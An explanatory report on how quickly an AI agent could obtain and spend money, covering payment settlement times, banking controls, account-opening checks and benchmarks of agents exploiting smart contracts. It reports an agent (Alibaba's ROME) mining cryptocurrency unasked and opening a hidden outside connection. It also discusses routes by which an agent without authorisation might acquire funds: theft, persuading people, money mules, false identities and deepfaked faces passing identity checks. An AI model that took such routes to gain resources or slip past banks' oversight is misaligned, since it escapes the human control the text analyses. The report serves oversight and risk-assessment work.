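# How fast an AI could move and spend money: payment settlement, banking controls and large purchases

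## What has to happen before money buys anything

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, and some agents now have tools that place orders and make payments. How quickly an agent could move money and make large purchases with it depends partly on the AI, but more on how banks handle payment instructions and what sellers require before they ship.

In a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton argued that payments are a practical place to watch and restrain AI agents, because a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems handle most payments and already have legal duties to monitor and block them. He thinks this largely holds despite cryptocurrency, since procurement and hiring still run mostly through regulated finance. In his example of an agent overspending,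 a journalist's shopping agent paid $31 for a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. For larger sums, timing matters a lot, because a bank can stop a payment it has not yet made far more easily than it can recover one.

### One payment, from instruction to delivery

Suppose a company orders machine tools from a foreign supplier that wants payment before it ships them. The company, or an agent acting for it, sends its bank a payment order, which is an instruction to pay. The bank checks that the order is genuine, that the account holds enough money and that nothing about the payment looks wrong. Once the order has passed every test in the payment system's rules, it has reached "acceptance for settlement", a term from *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* by the CPMI, the committee of central banks that sets standards for payment systems.

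The next step is clearing, in which the banks transmit and reconcile the payment details and sometimes offset payments against one another. Only information has moved up to this point. Settlement is the transfer of money that discharges what one party's bank owes the other's. Some systems settle each payment individually and immediately, while others settle payments in batches at set times of day. Banks in different countries often have no shared system, so the money passes through a correspondent bank, which holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments on its behalf.

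Finality is the point after which the system can no longer undo a settled transfer. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for high-value payments, transfers become final when they settle. *Appendix B*, the glossary to a US regulators' handbook on wholesale payments, describes Fedwire payments as final once processed. In other systems a transfer may be provisional for a while, meaning that someone still has a right, by law or agreement, to revoke it. An account balance on a screen doesn't necessarily show whether the money is final. CPMI calls final settlement "a legally defined moment", so anyone who needs to know when it happens has to look it up in the rules.

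After a payment becomes final between banks, the supplier still can't spend the money until its bank credits its account, usually after running its own checks. Even then, the company has bought nothing until the supplier matches the money to an order, vets a customer it may never have dealt with, and finds the goods.

Payment terminology is little help in describing this last step, the seller's agreement to fill a buyer's order. The ECB's *Glossary of terms related to payment, clearing and settlement systems* (2008) uses "acceptance" to mean either that a transfer system has taken in an order for processing or that a merchant takes a given brand of card. CPMI's definition of a payment as the transfer of a monetary claim on a party "acceptable to the payee" hints at the seller's role, since it gives the seller a say in what counts as money. The seller also has a say in whom it sells to.

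### The message arrives long before the money

Swift runs the messaging network that carries banks' instructions for most cross-border payments. The money itself moves between accounts that banks hold with one another. According to Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026), 75% of payments on the network reach the beneficiary's bank within ten minutes, but on average that leg takes less than 20% of the total journey time. The other 80% or so is spent at the beneficiary's bank, where staff and software process the payment, check it and credit the customer.

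An older and more detailed study, *SWIFT gpi data indicate drivers of fast cross-border payments* (Nilsson, Bouther and colleagues, 2022), found the same pattern in about 20 million payments from September and October 2020. Intermediary banks handled 78% of payments in under five minutes, but beneficiary banks only 33%. The median payment took 1 hour 38 minutes from end to end, while a minority of very slow payments pulled the mean up to 8 hours 36 minutes. The median is therefore a good starting point for estimating how long a routine payment will take, but not how long a difficult one might.

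These figures leave out more waiting than they seem to. For the time at the beneficiary's bank, Nilsson and colleagues counted only processing time, which excludes nights between business days, weekends and public holidays. A payment that arrives on Friday evening and reaches the customer's account on Monday morning can therefore appear quick in the data. Swift's *Spotlight on speed* explains that the record begins when the sending institution puts the payment on the network, so it excludes any earlier review by the payer's bank. The record ends when the beneficiary's bank credits the account, so it also excludes everything the seller does afterwards.

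In the 2022 study, the amount of a payment was uncorrelated with its speed. But the sample contains only payments with a confirmed credit at the receiving end, so it excludes any that a bank refused. Ordinary trade payments between established customers are also not much of a guide to how a bank would treat a sudden large transfer from a new customer.

### Latency, throughput and a simple estimate

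Each stage of the chain has a latency, the time from starting the stage to its first usable result, and a throughput, the amount of money it can pass per hour or per day. Low latency does not guarantee high throughput. A payment system may deliver within seconds but cap each payment at a modest sum, while the purchase of an office block may take months to arrange and then move $100 million in an afternoon.

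When the stages come in series, so that each needs a result from the one before, the time to the first purchase is the sum of the latencies:

L = l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ

The sustained rate is the throughput of the slowest stage, since money piles up in front of it however fast the others run:

R = the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

Deploying a total amount A then takes roughly

T ≈ L + A / R

The formula assumes that the stages overlap, with the bank passing the next payment while the seller works on the previous order. If each purchase had to finish before the next could start, the rate would be much lower. The formula also treats latency as independent of the amount, although a bigger order may get a longer review.

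In this example, an agent acting for a company has $60 million to spend on equipment. The numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Stage (invented figures) | Latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions: choosing suppliers, preparing orders | 1 day | $200 million a day |
| Bank's review of outgoing payments | 2 days | $2 million a day |
| Transfer and crediting | 1 day | $50 million a day |
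| Seller's checks and acceptance of the order | 3 days | $5 million a day |
| Dispatch and delivery | 3 days | $10 million a day |

The latencies add up to 10 days and the slowest stage, the bank, passes $2 million a day, so moving the whole $60 million takes about 10 + 60/2 = 40 days. If the agent made its decisions instantly, the total would fall to 39 days. If the bank let through $4 million a day, it would fall to 25. Raising the bank's rate above $5 million a day would save no more time, because the seller's checks would then be the slowest stage.

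Whether latency or throughput matters more depends on the amount. In this example, each adds ten days at $20 million. Latency would account for almost all of the time needed to spend $200,000, and throughput for almost all of the time needed to spend $1 billion. Much of the disagreement about how fast an AI could spend money may come from people having different sums in mind.

### Why faster thinking helps less than it seems to

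Suppose decisions take up a share s of the total time, and an AI makes them k times faster while everything else stays as it was. If the old total was 1, the new total is (1 − s) + s/k, and the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

However large k is, the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − s). If decisions take one day out of ten, s is 0.1 and the ceiling is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The process can run at most about 11% faster, taking nine days instead of ten.

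This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 against the idea that designers could make computers ever faster by adding processors. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were housekeeping that seemed to have to run in sequence, and he estimated that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations; the formula is a later restatement. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to office work, with AI agents in place of processors.

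Because of this ceiling, exactly how fast an AI thinks matters fairly little here. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what powerful AI might do, Amodei imagined systems working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but added that the response time of the physical world or of other software might limit them. In the ten-day example, an agent at 10 times human speed finishes in 9.1 days, and one at 100 times finishes in 9.01 days, about two hours sooner.

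There is some evidence that organisations run into the same limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company thinks overstates the real gain in productivity, and that human review had become a new bottleneck. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) argues that an agent designing computer chips can produce more candidate designs than engineers can inspect, so that fewer designs are accepted as more are proposed. Wang does not measure this effect, but the argument carries over easily to a bank's review desk, where an agent that sends ten times as many payment orders to the same few reviewers may lengthen its own queue.

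The 11% is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on s being small. In a company where a purchase spends six days out of ten waiting for a signature, s is 0.6 and the ceiling on the speedup is 2.5 times. An agent that needs no signatures could then buy things in 40% of the time that the company's records would predict. An estimate of an AI's speed based on human purchasing times should therefore exclude the buyer's internal delays but include those of the bank and the seller.

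Amdahl's law also treats the other stages as fixed, but an agent may be able to choose among them. Buying from a supplier that has stock and already knows the customer involves less waiting than buying from one that has neither. Choosing suppliers well depends more on judgement than on speed, and it can save days that faster thinking could not. More broadly, Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first but to find ways around many of the bottlenecks over time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also discusses Gustafson's law, a reply to Amdahl's in which extra capacity is used to do more tasks in the same time instead of one task faster. An agent could prepare a hundred purchases at once, but this raises the total only until the purchases reach a stage they share, such as a limit on the account that pays for them all.

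When payments leave on a fixed timetable, preparing an order faster helps only if it catches an earlier batch. Suppose a bank sends its last batch of the week at five on Friday. Orders ready at noon and at four both leave at five, so finishing four hours sooner gains nothing. But an order ready at ten past five waits until Monday, so finishing it twenty minutes sooner would avoid the weekend's delay. The ceiling of 1/(1 − s) is therefore best read as an average over many payments, since a single payment can gain more than that or nothing at all.

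### Technical, precautionary and commercial delay

Once the decisions are made, three kinds of delay remain. Technical delays come from systems' operating hours, batch settlement and incompatible message formats. Precautionary delays are the checks and holds that banks or regulators deliberately impose. Commercial delays occur while the seller checks the customer and finds or makes the goods.

Technical and precautionary delays are hard to tell apart from outside. Swift traces slow crediting to regulation, currency controls, uneven data standards, financial-crime checks and domestic payment systems, and several of these involve both kinds of delay. Missing data, for instance, is a technical fault that sends a payment to a person for checking. Nilsson and colleagues found longer processing times in countries with capital controls and in countries whose banks are offline for more of the day,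 but they could not determine how much each feature contributed because the two tend to occur together. There is no good basis yet for estimating how much of the "last mile" delay is technical and how much is precautionary.

The distinction still matters because an AI's speed affects each kind of delay differently. It has almost no effect on technical delay. An agent can have a complete, correctly formatted instruction ready before the deadline, which avoids some manual repair, but it cannot open a system outside its operating hours. Only the operator can extend those hours, and operators have been doing so for reasons unrelated to AI.

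Part of a precautionary delay is spent waiting for the customer to answer questions. If a reviewer asks for an invoice or an explanation, an AI agent can reply in seconds where a company might take two days. The agent's speed doesn't shorten the reviewer's queue or any fixed holding period. Banks can use AI too, and a bank that clears routine alerts faster could choose to release payments sooner or to spend the saved time examining unusual ones more closely.

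Commercial delay varies the most. If a seller takes orders by software and already knows the customer, the sale may need no human attention and can then finish in seconds. If the seller wants references or a signed contract, the agent can save time by replying quickly, but the sale still has to wait for a person to read the replies. A factory with a full order book will make the buyer wait while it fills earlier orders.

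## What money an AI agent can already reach

An agent that can already use a company's bank account is much closer to making a purchase than one that must first find money. Most questions about how fast an AI could spend assume one of three starting positions. The authorised agent pays from a firm's existing accounts, with the firm's permission. The crypto-holding agent controls cryptocurrency that it has earned or stolen, but has no bank account. The penniless agent has no money and no account of any kind.

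An agent can move between these positions. A penniless agent that steals cryptocurrency becomes a crypto-holding one, and an authorised agent becomes more or less penniless once its firm notices a problem and cancels its access. Anyone making an estimate should say which position they assume, because the same software might take minutes to make a payment from one position and never manage it from another.

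### The authorised agent

The simplest way to let an agent spend is to give it a password or card number, which lets it do almost anything the customer could. Payment companies have been building schemes that give the agent less access. Their main tools are mandates, which record what the customer has agreed to; tokens, which stand in for the card number or password and which the issuer can cancel separately; and caps on the amount.

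Google's scheme requires a mandate, a cryptographically sealed record of the user's original instruction, behind every transaction, according to Currency News' *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026). American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* reports that American Express lets customers set conditions, such as buying a product if it costs less than $300, and will cover the agent's errors. Mastercard's Agent Pay recognises and authenticates the agent itself, so that the bank and the shop both know software is placing the order (Westpac NZ, 2026).

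The card industry has not agreed on a common way to prove that a customer delegated a purchase. EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for this in September and asked for comments.

Some schemes need a person's approval only at the start. *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), by the payments firm GoCardless, describes a test with Trussell, a UK food-bank charity. An agent guides a donor through setting up a Direct Debit in a chat window, and the donor confirms it. The charity then collects an agreed amount on an agreed schedule. The agent's speed affects how soon the first donation arrives, but not the rate at which money moves afterwards.

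The spending cap may well slow an authorised agent more than any other stage of a purchase. An agent limited to $300 a purchase and a hundred purchases a day could spend at most $30,000 a day, so it would need about five and a half years to spend $60 million on equipment. A firm that wanted an agent to buy machinery would more likely connect the agent to the business payment service the firm already has with its bank, and set a much higher limit.

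It is unclear how many firms go that far. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey published in October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covered only financial firms that chose to respond, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

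### How banks have responded

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant that can shop and pay bills, and banks began to worry about customers giving their passwords to agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes how financial firms responded in October. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and Citigroup said it does not permit them to log in or make transactions. The head of the broker Charles Schwab said his firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. These firms still allow some read-only access through approved data services, so an agent may be able to see a customer's balance without being able to spend it.

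Wells Fargo does not block agents, but under terms that took effect on 24 November, customers use them at their own risk. The bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. It disclaims any duty to monitor agents but can end their access at any time. JPMorgan has a similar clause starting in January 2027, alongside its ban. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) says the general message to customers is that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

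A bank can block an agent only if it notices it, and sources disagree on how well banks do this. National Law Review's article argues that an agent using a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems. But a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Schwab's count of 10 to 20 attempts a week includes only those it caught. Morgan Stanley reported seeing no rogue agents on its systems, which could mean either that there were none or that they were hard to recognise. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

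Britain's largest banks have taken similar steps. The Turkish finance site Hisse.net, in *HSBC dahil 5 dev bankadan kritik karar! Yapay zekaya hesap erişimi yasaklandı*, lists HSBC, Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide, and says their restrictions differ. Some banks prohibit transactions the account holder has not directly approved. Lloyds' finance director said the bank had found no sign of agents in customer accounts, so its measures seem to be a precaution.

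Banks would have a financial reason to keep outside agents away from deposits even if the agents were perfectly safe. Agents could move customers' idle balances into accounts that pay more interest. That could cost US banks $47 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by National Law Review. Many banks will probably still let agents in eventually, through channels the banks control. Schwab is developing such connections, though without the power to move money. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive said his bank was working with AI companies to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account.

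Bank of America, NatWest and four other banks (ASB, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and ING) had also jointly published principles for agent payments on 22 September. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint that nobody has clearly settled who pays when something goes wrong. The banks also warned that some providers might steer agents towards payment methods with weaker safeguards. Methods with fewer checks are often faster.

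Regulators have so far left much of this to the banks. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, but it left the decision to them. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI, which may make them cautious about accepting such payments.

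Most of these restrictions concern outside agents that log in to personal accounts. They may hardly affect a company whose bank has agreed to take payment instructions from the company's software. But National Law Review's article suggests that banks also consider adding agent clauses to their treasury management agreements, the contracts under which businesses manage and pay out large sums.

### The crypto-holding agent

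An AI agent doesn't need a bank's permission to use a cryptocurrency wallet, so the main question is how much it could put in one. The most careful measurements are of theft from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents up to an hour with a simulated copy of the blockchain and counted how much simulated money each agent took.

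Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. But real attackers had exploited many of those contracts before the models' training data ended, so the models may have learned about the attacks in training. Among contracts attacked after that point, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or about 56%, taking at most $4.6 million in simulated funds.

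Two flaws account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 come to roughly $370,000, or about $22,000 each. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount depended mainly on how much money a contract held, not on how complex the attack was. An agent stealing this way would therefore go through long stretches of small sums, with an occasional large one. In November 2025, for example, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application.

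Xiao and colleagues also tried 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. That profit assumes nobody else exploits the flaws first. Four days after the agents found one of them, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

The profit was tiny, but it may have grown since. Across four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. The amount agents stole in simulation from the 2025 contracts doubled every 1.3 months over a year. Xiao and colleagues expect this growth to level off, and it must eventually, because agents cannot steal more than the vulnerable contracts hold.

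EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec, seemed to show that agents were already good at such thefts. It uses 120 flaws from past security audits. The best agent detected 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. The developers concluded that finding a flaw was harder than exploiting it.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, got a very different result when they tested agents on 22 real thefts. All 22 took place after the release of every model tested, so no model could have read about them. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but when five agents tried to exploit each of the 22 cases, none completed a profitable theft. On this evidence, an agent that can find a flaw can't necessarily use it to steal money.

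OpenZeppelin (2026) raised the same concern about training data. Its researchers also found that EVMbench labels as high-severity at least four flaws that nobody could exploit. Such errors could push a score either way, since an agent gains credit for reporting a false flaw and loses it for correctly ignoring one. Both critics have a commercial interest, as OpenZeppelin sells smart contract audits and Zhou works at BlockSec, another security company. The 110 failures are hard to attribute to bias, however, because a program graded them by checking whether the attacker made a profit.

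It's harder to explain why SCONE-bench agents succeeded so often on thefts that were also new to them. SCONE-bench counted the best of eight tries, and each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at 2025 prices. The agents in the re-evaluation had to prepare the necessary tokens themselves. If working capital explains much of the gap, SCONE-bench's results apply more to an agent that is already rich than to one starting from nothing. Every model in these tests came out by February 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

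An agent can also get cryptocurrency by mining it. Currency News reports that in late 2025, engineers at Alibaba investigated a security alarm and suspected a break-in. They found that ROME, the company's own experimental agent, had been using company machines to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside server. Alibaba's researchers called this an unintended side effect of training. The column claims that ROME had worked out that more computing power would bring better results, but the events it describes don't establish that. The case is evidence that an agent may start acquiring money without being asked, but the column gives no figure for how much ROME mined, so we can't estimate the rate from this case.

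Once it has cryptocurrency, an agent can buy some things directly. In September 2025, Coinbase and Cloudflare launched x402, a payment standard that lets software pay for an online service from a crypto wallet about as fast as a web page loads. It had handled more than 100 million transactions by the end of the year, according to Currency News. That count doesn't show how much money moved, and automatic payments for online services are probably small. Sellers of machine tools or buildings will usually want bank money, so the agent then needs an exchange or another business willing to convert its cryptocurrency.

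### The penniless agent

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested in 2025 whether models could do the things an AI would need to do to copy itself and survive on its own, including getting money or computing power. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. According to its abstract, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when allowed ten attempts at each task. On the hardest version of each family, it did so for only nine.

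In tests, models could handle cryptocurrency transactions and navigate the websites of companies that rent out computers. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple simulated identity check like the one customers must pass to open an account. The Institute concluded that models would face serious barriers to ordinary finance without human help.

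That finding should not serve as a current estimate of what an agent with no money can do. It was about early-2025 models, and the Institute expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially as image generation got better. *RepliBench* also tested each ability separately, in simulation, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could carry out the whole sequence against real companies.

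An agent with no money also has costs. GPT-5 used an average of $1.22 of computing to examine one smart contract, and most contracts yielded nothing. Until the agent has an income, it has to run on computers that somebody else pays for, and it stops if they notice and switch it off. The time this agent would take to get its first usable dollar is the most uncertain figure in the estimate, because a person might give it money within an hour, or it might never get any.

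### Would cutting off money stop an agent?

Denton argues for restraining AI agents through their payments. He compares payments with the advanced chips that governments use to control AI development. Governments can count chips, detect their use and deny them to particular buyers, and he thinks payments offer the same kind of control once an AI is in use. His suggestions include registering agents' wallets, capping what those wallets can spend, and letting authorities cut agents off in an emergency. Governments can relax the rules if the fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

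His argument depends on the premise that an AI without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. This is probably too strong as a general claim. ROME reportedly took computing power rather than buying it. An agent might also persuade people to act for it or to pay for things themselves, and then it would have no account for a bank to close. Still, taking things tends to alert the owner, as it did at Alibaba, whereas a seller who has been paid has no reason to complain.

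The premise is much more convincing for large purchases. An agent can steal computing time over a network, but not a factory's worth of machine tools. Somebody has to pay the manufacturer, usually through a regulated firm. Even with cryptocurrency, Denton expects exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar) to become places where authorities can step in.

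Detection is a weaker part of his argument. A bank can see every payment from an account without knowing whether a person or an agent ordered it. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) asks whether a central body should set rules for identifying agents, as authorities already do for customers. Meta is working on a protocol that would tell companies when one of its agents is acting for a customer. The protocol would help detect agents whose makers cooperate, but an agent avoiding restrictions would have good reason not to identify itself.

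Even when a bank can identify an agent, cutting it off protects only the money that has not yet left. If an agent can spend R dollars a day and people take d days to notice and stop it, it can spend up to R × d dollars. At $2 million a day, a three-day delay could cost $6 million. Faster detection reduces d, but it depends on the bank recognising that something is wrong. A daily spending cap reduces R whether or not the bank can tell who is using the account.

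## Opening a bank account

An agent usually needs a bank account before it can pay a large supplier. The wait for an account depends on the bank and on whose name is on the application. A person can often open one the same day, while a company may wait from a day to several months.

### A personal account

The applicant first gives identity data, such as a name, address and date of birth. The bank must then verify that this person exists and that the applicant is that person. These checks are often called KYC, short for "know your customer". In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie or short video. Software compares the two faces and runs a liveness test, which is meant to distinguish a live person from a photograph or recording.

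Not every bank asks for all of this. Which?'s *Where can you open a bank account the quickest?*, an older comparison of large UK banks, found that NatWest required photo ID and a selfie from every online applicant. HSBC and Lloyds first tried to confirm the applicant's identity electronically and asked for documents only if that failed. The online applications took about eight to ten minutes.

The bank also checks the applicant's name against sanctions lists of people and firms it may not serve, and against records of past fraud. It then gives the applicant a risk rating. Software can approve a low-risk applicant immediately, but a possible match on a list usually goes to an employee.

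The identity check is quick when it works. The British government's app for checking identity documents takes less than two and a half minutes on average, according to the Companies House post *Making identity verification simple, secure and trusted* (2025). Companies House, the UK's company registry, uses the app to verify directors. One reader who commented on the post reported needing four hours and three calls to a helpdesk. Another, a Malian living in France, said the app read his passport's chip but the service rejected him after the face scan. People with complaints are more likely to comment, but the average probably leaves out those who never complete the check.

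Monzo's *Information about our Personal Current Account Services* shows that in late 2026 the app-based bank completed the whole process the same day for 94% of personal accounts and within five days for 99%. Its customers can use the app to make payments immediately. Metro Bank, which has branches, reported opening 93% of accounts the same day in 2025. Nationwide's *Service Quality Metrics* gives a same-day share of 29%, but Which? once found it to be 100%, so a single bank's speed can change a lot.

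A new account is empty, so the customer can't spend from it until money arrives. Banks often set lower payment limits for new customers and raise them after a period of ordinary use. US rules also let banks hold some deposited cheques for longer during an account's first 30 days. It may therefore take weeks before the customer can use the account for large sums, even if it opened in minutes.

### A company account

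Somebody must incorporate a company, by entering it on an official register, before it can apply for an account. The bank then runs personal checks on the people behind the company, including its beneficial owners, who ultimately own or control it. The bank also asks what the company does, what payments it expects to make and where its money comes from. An AI agent may answer quickly, but a new company has no trading history to support its answers.

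Britain has good data on how long it takes to open an account because the FCA's *Information about current account services* introduced rules requiring banks to publish it. The times vary widely. Starling Bank, which is app-based, reports opening nearly all business accounts the same day, as does Metro Bank in its *Information about our business current account services*. Santander's *Service quality information* and Lloyds Bank's *Service Quality Information for business current accounts* show averages of several days. The two slowest banks are Handelsbanken (*FCA service quality information*), which prefers to meet new customers in person, and NatWest (*FCA Service Measures*, 2026).

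| Bank (period or publication date) | Opened same day | Average time to open | 99% open within | Average further wait for internet banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank (late 2024) | 99% | 1 day | 1 day | 0 days |
| Metro Bank (Q3 2026) | 98% | 0 days | 5 days | 0 days |
| Santander (Q3 2026) | 25% | 4 days | 31 days | 5 days |
| Lloyds Bank (Q3 2026) | 47% | 6 days | 65 days | 5 days |
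| Handelsbanken (2025) | 3% | 22 days | 84 days | 4 days |
| NatWest (May 2026) | 0% | 23 days | 125 days | 16 days |

Lloyds takes six days on average to open an account, but 47% of customers get theirs the same day, so the other 53% must wait about 11 days on average (6/0.53). A bank with a lower same-day share can still be faster on average. Danske Bank's *Business Current Account Information* reports no same-day openings but an average of three days, half that of Lloyds.

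"Open" here means that the customer can pay money in. Paying it out usually requires internet banking, and NatWest customers wait another 16 days on average before they can add new payees and pay them. That average assumes that the customer sets up the bank's extra payment security on the day they register for internet banking. Adding the two average waits shows that a NatWest customer needs about 39 days, on average, to get an account that can pay a new supplier. The 99% figures can't be added this way, because the customers who wait longest for one stage may not be the ones who wait longest for the other.

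These times are also shorter than an applicant's real wait, because they are measured from when the bank has every document it asked for and assume that it needs nothing more. They also exclude applicants the bank rejects. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4661900*, a decision on a complaint about Starling, the ombudsman found that the bank could refuse a company an account without explaining why, even though the man applying was already a Starling customer himself.

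Most of this data describes small and medium-sized businesses. Handelsbanken publishes no information about opening accounts for larger ones. A group with subsidiaries in several countries has more owners and documents for a bank to check, so its wait is likely to be closer to the longest in the table.

### What the law requires

In the US, the customer identification rule requires banks to collect a person's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, as Winston & Strawn's *Trump administration considers requiring banks to collect citizenship information from their customers* explains. Banks can verify these details with documents, by other means such as databases, or both. They may finish verifying them within a reasonable time after the account opens, so an open account doesn't prove the bank has completed its checks.

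For company accounts, a 2016 rule also requires banks to identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Banks collect each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or equivalent, according to LexBlog.

Until 13 February 2026, US banks had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opened an account. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, then relaxed the requirement. Banks must still do these checks when a company opens its first account with them, when facts cast doubt on information it gave earlier, and when their own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden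 for covered financial institutions* notes that banks had long complained about collecting the same information repeatedly. The change could save time for an agent working for an established customer, but not for one opening a new company's first account.

The US government has given up most of its register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but the Treasury suspended enforcement against US companies and citizens in March 2025. An interim rule later that month exempted US companies and left only about 20,000 foreign companies covered, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. A final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting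 Requirements for U.S. Companies*. FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Banks must still ask companies who owns them. But a bank that doubts a US company's answer has no federal register to check it against, and neither does an investigator who later traces the money.

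US identity rules could become stricter. An executive order in May 2026 told the Treasury and financial regulators to consider stronger identification requirements by mid-November, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The order does not itself change what banks have to check. ICBA's *Executive order avoids citizenship collection requirements* (2026) says that it does not make banks collect citizenship information.

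Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required a company's directors to verify their identities before it can be incorporated, and its beneficial owners have another 14 days to do so, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Directors can use a biometric passport from any country, according to *Verify your identity for Companies House*. Verification usually adds only minutes to the process.

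A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). In September 2026 a court imposed small fines, between £80 and £307, on the first three people convicted of acting as directors without verification. British banks still have to run their own checks because the money-laundering regulations don't let them rely on the register alone.

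EU banks currently follow national laws based on a 2015 directive, which generally treat someone as a beneficial owner if they hold more than 25% of a company. A single EU regulation is due to replace much of this from 10 July 2027, with a threshold of 25% or more. Under European Banking Authority guidelines that have applied since October 2023, banks should use a liveness test for remote applications when no employee takes part in the check.

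### How well remote checks work

A remote check can fail by accepting an impostor or by rejecting a genuine applicant. Researchers can measure the second error fairly easily with volunteers. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One of the more consistent products wrongly rejected about 10.5% of them, give or take 4.5 percentage points. A genuine applicant who is rejected may have to try again or visit a branch, which can add days to a stage that normally takes minutes.

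It is much harder to find out how many impostors get through, because a bank can count only those it eventually catches. Synthetic identities, which combine real details with invented ones, are especially hard to count because there may be no individual victim to complain, and the bank may record its loss as an unpaid debt. Companies that sell identity checks publish figures on attempted fraud, but a rise in detected attempts could mean more fraud or better detection.

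There is firm evidence that some AI-generated images can pass identity checks. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight stolen identity cards in 90 loan applications and 54 attempts to register bank accounts. Its AI-generated faces had passed facial recognition checks at least 20 times. FinCEN said in a November 2024 alert that US financial firms had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, including altered or invented identity documents. Neither source gives a failure rate for the checks.

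Similarly, Companies House says that better detection prevented more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations, according to ABC Money, but nobody knows how many it missed. The identity-check results in *RepliBench* come from early-2025 models and are too old to help here.

### Whose name goes on the account

No major legal system treats an AI as a person who can own money or sign a contract. An AI has no date of birth or passport to give a bank. Forming a company does not solve this, because the bank will ask which people own and run it. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director.

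The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law may permit software to control a limited liability company that has no human members. Other legal scholars dispute this. Even if Bayern is right, such a company would have trouble opening a bank account, because the bank must identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing the company. His argument therefore matters more for who can own property than for how soon an AI could open an account.

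So any account an AI agent uses has to be in the name of a real person, a company with people behind it, or a false identity. If a person is willing, the bank may take less than a day to open the account, and most of the delay comes from finding and persuading someone. That person may also change their mind or keep the money. A person who passes on somebody else's illicit money is a money mule, and banks look for mule accounts.

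A company account usually takes longer to open than a personal one, but it can make larger payments without seeming unusual. An AI authorised to act for a firm that already has an account doesn't have to wait.

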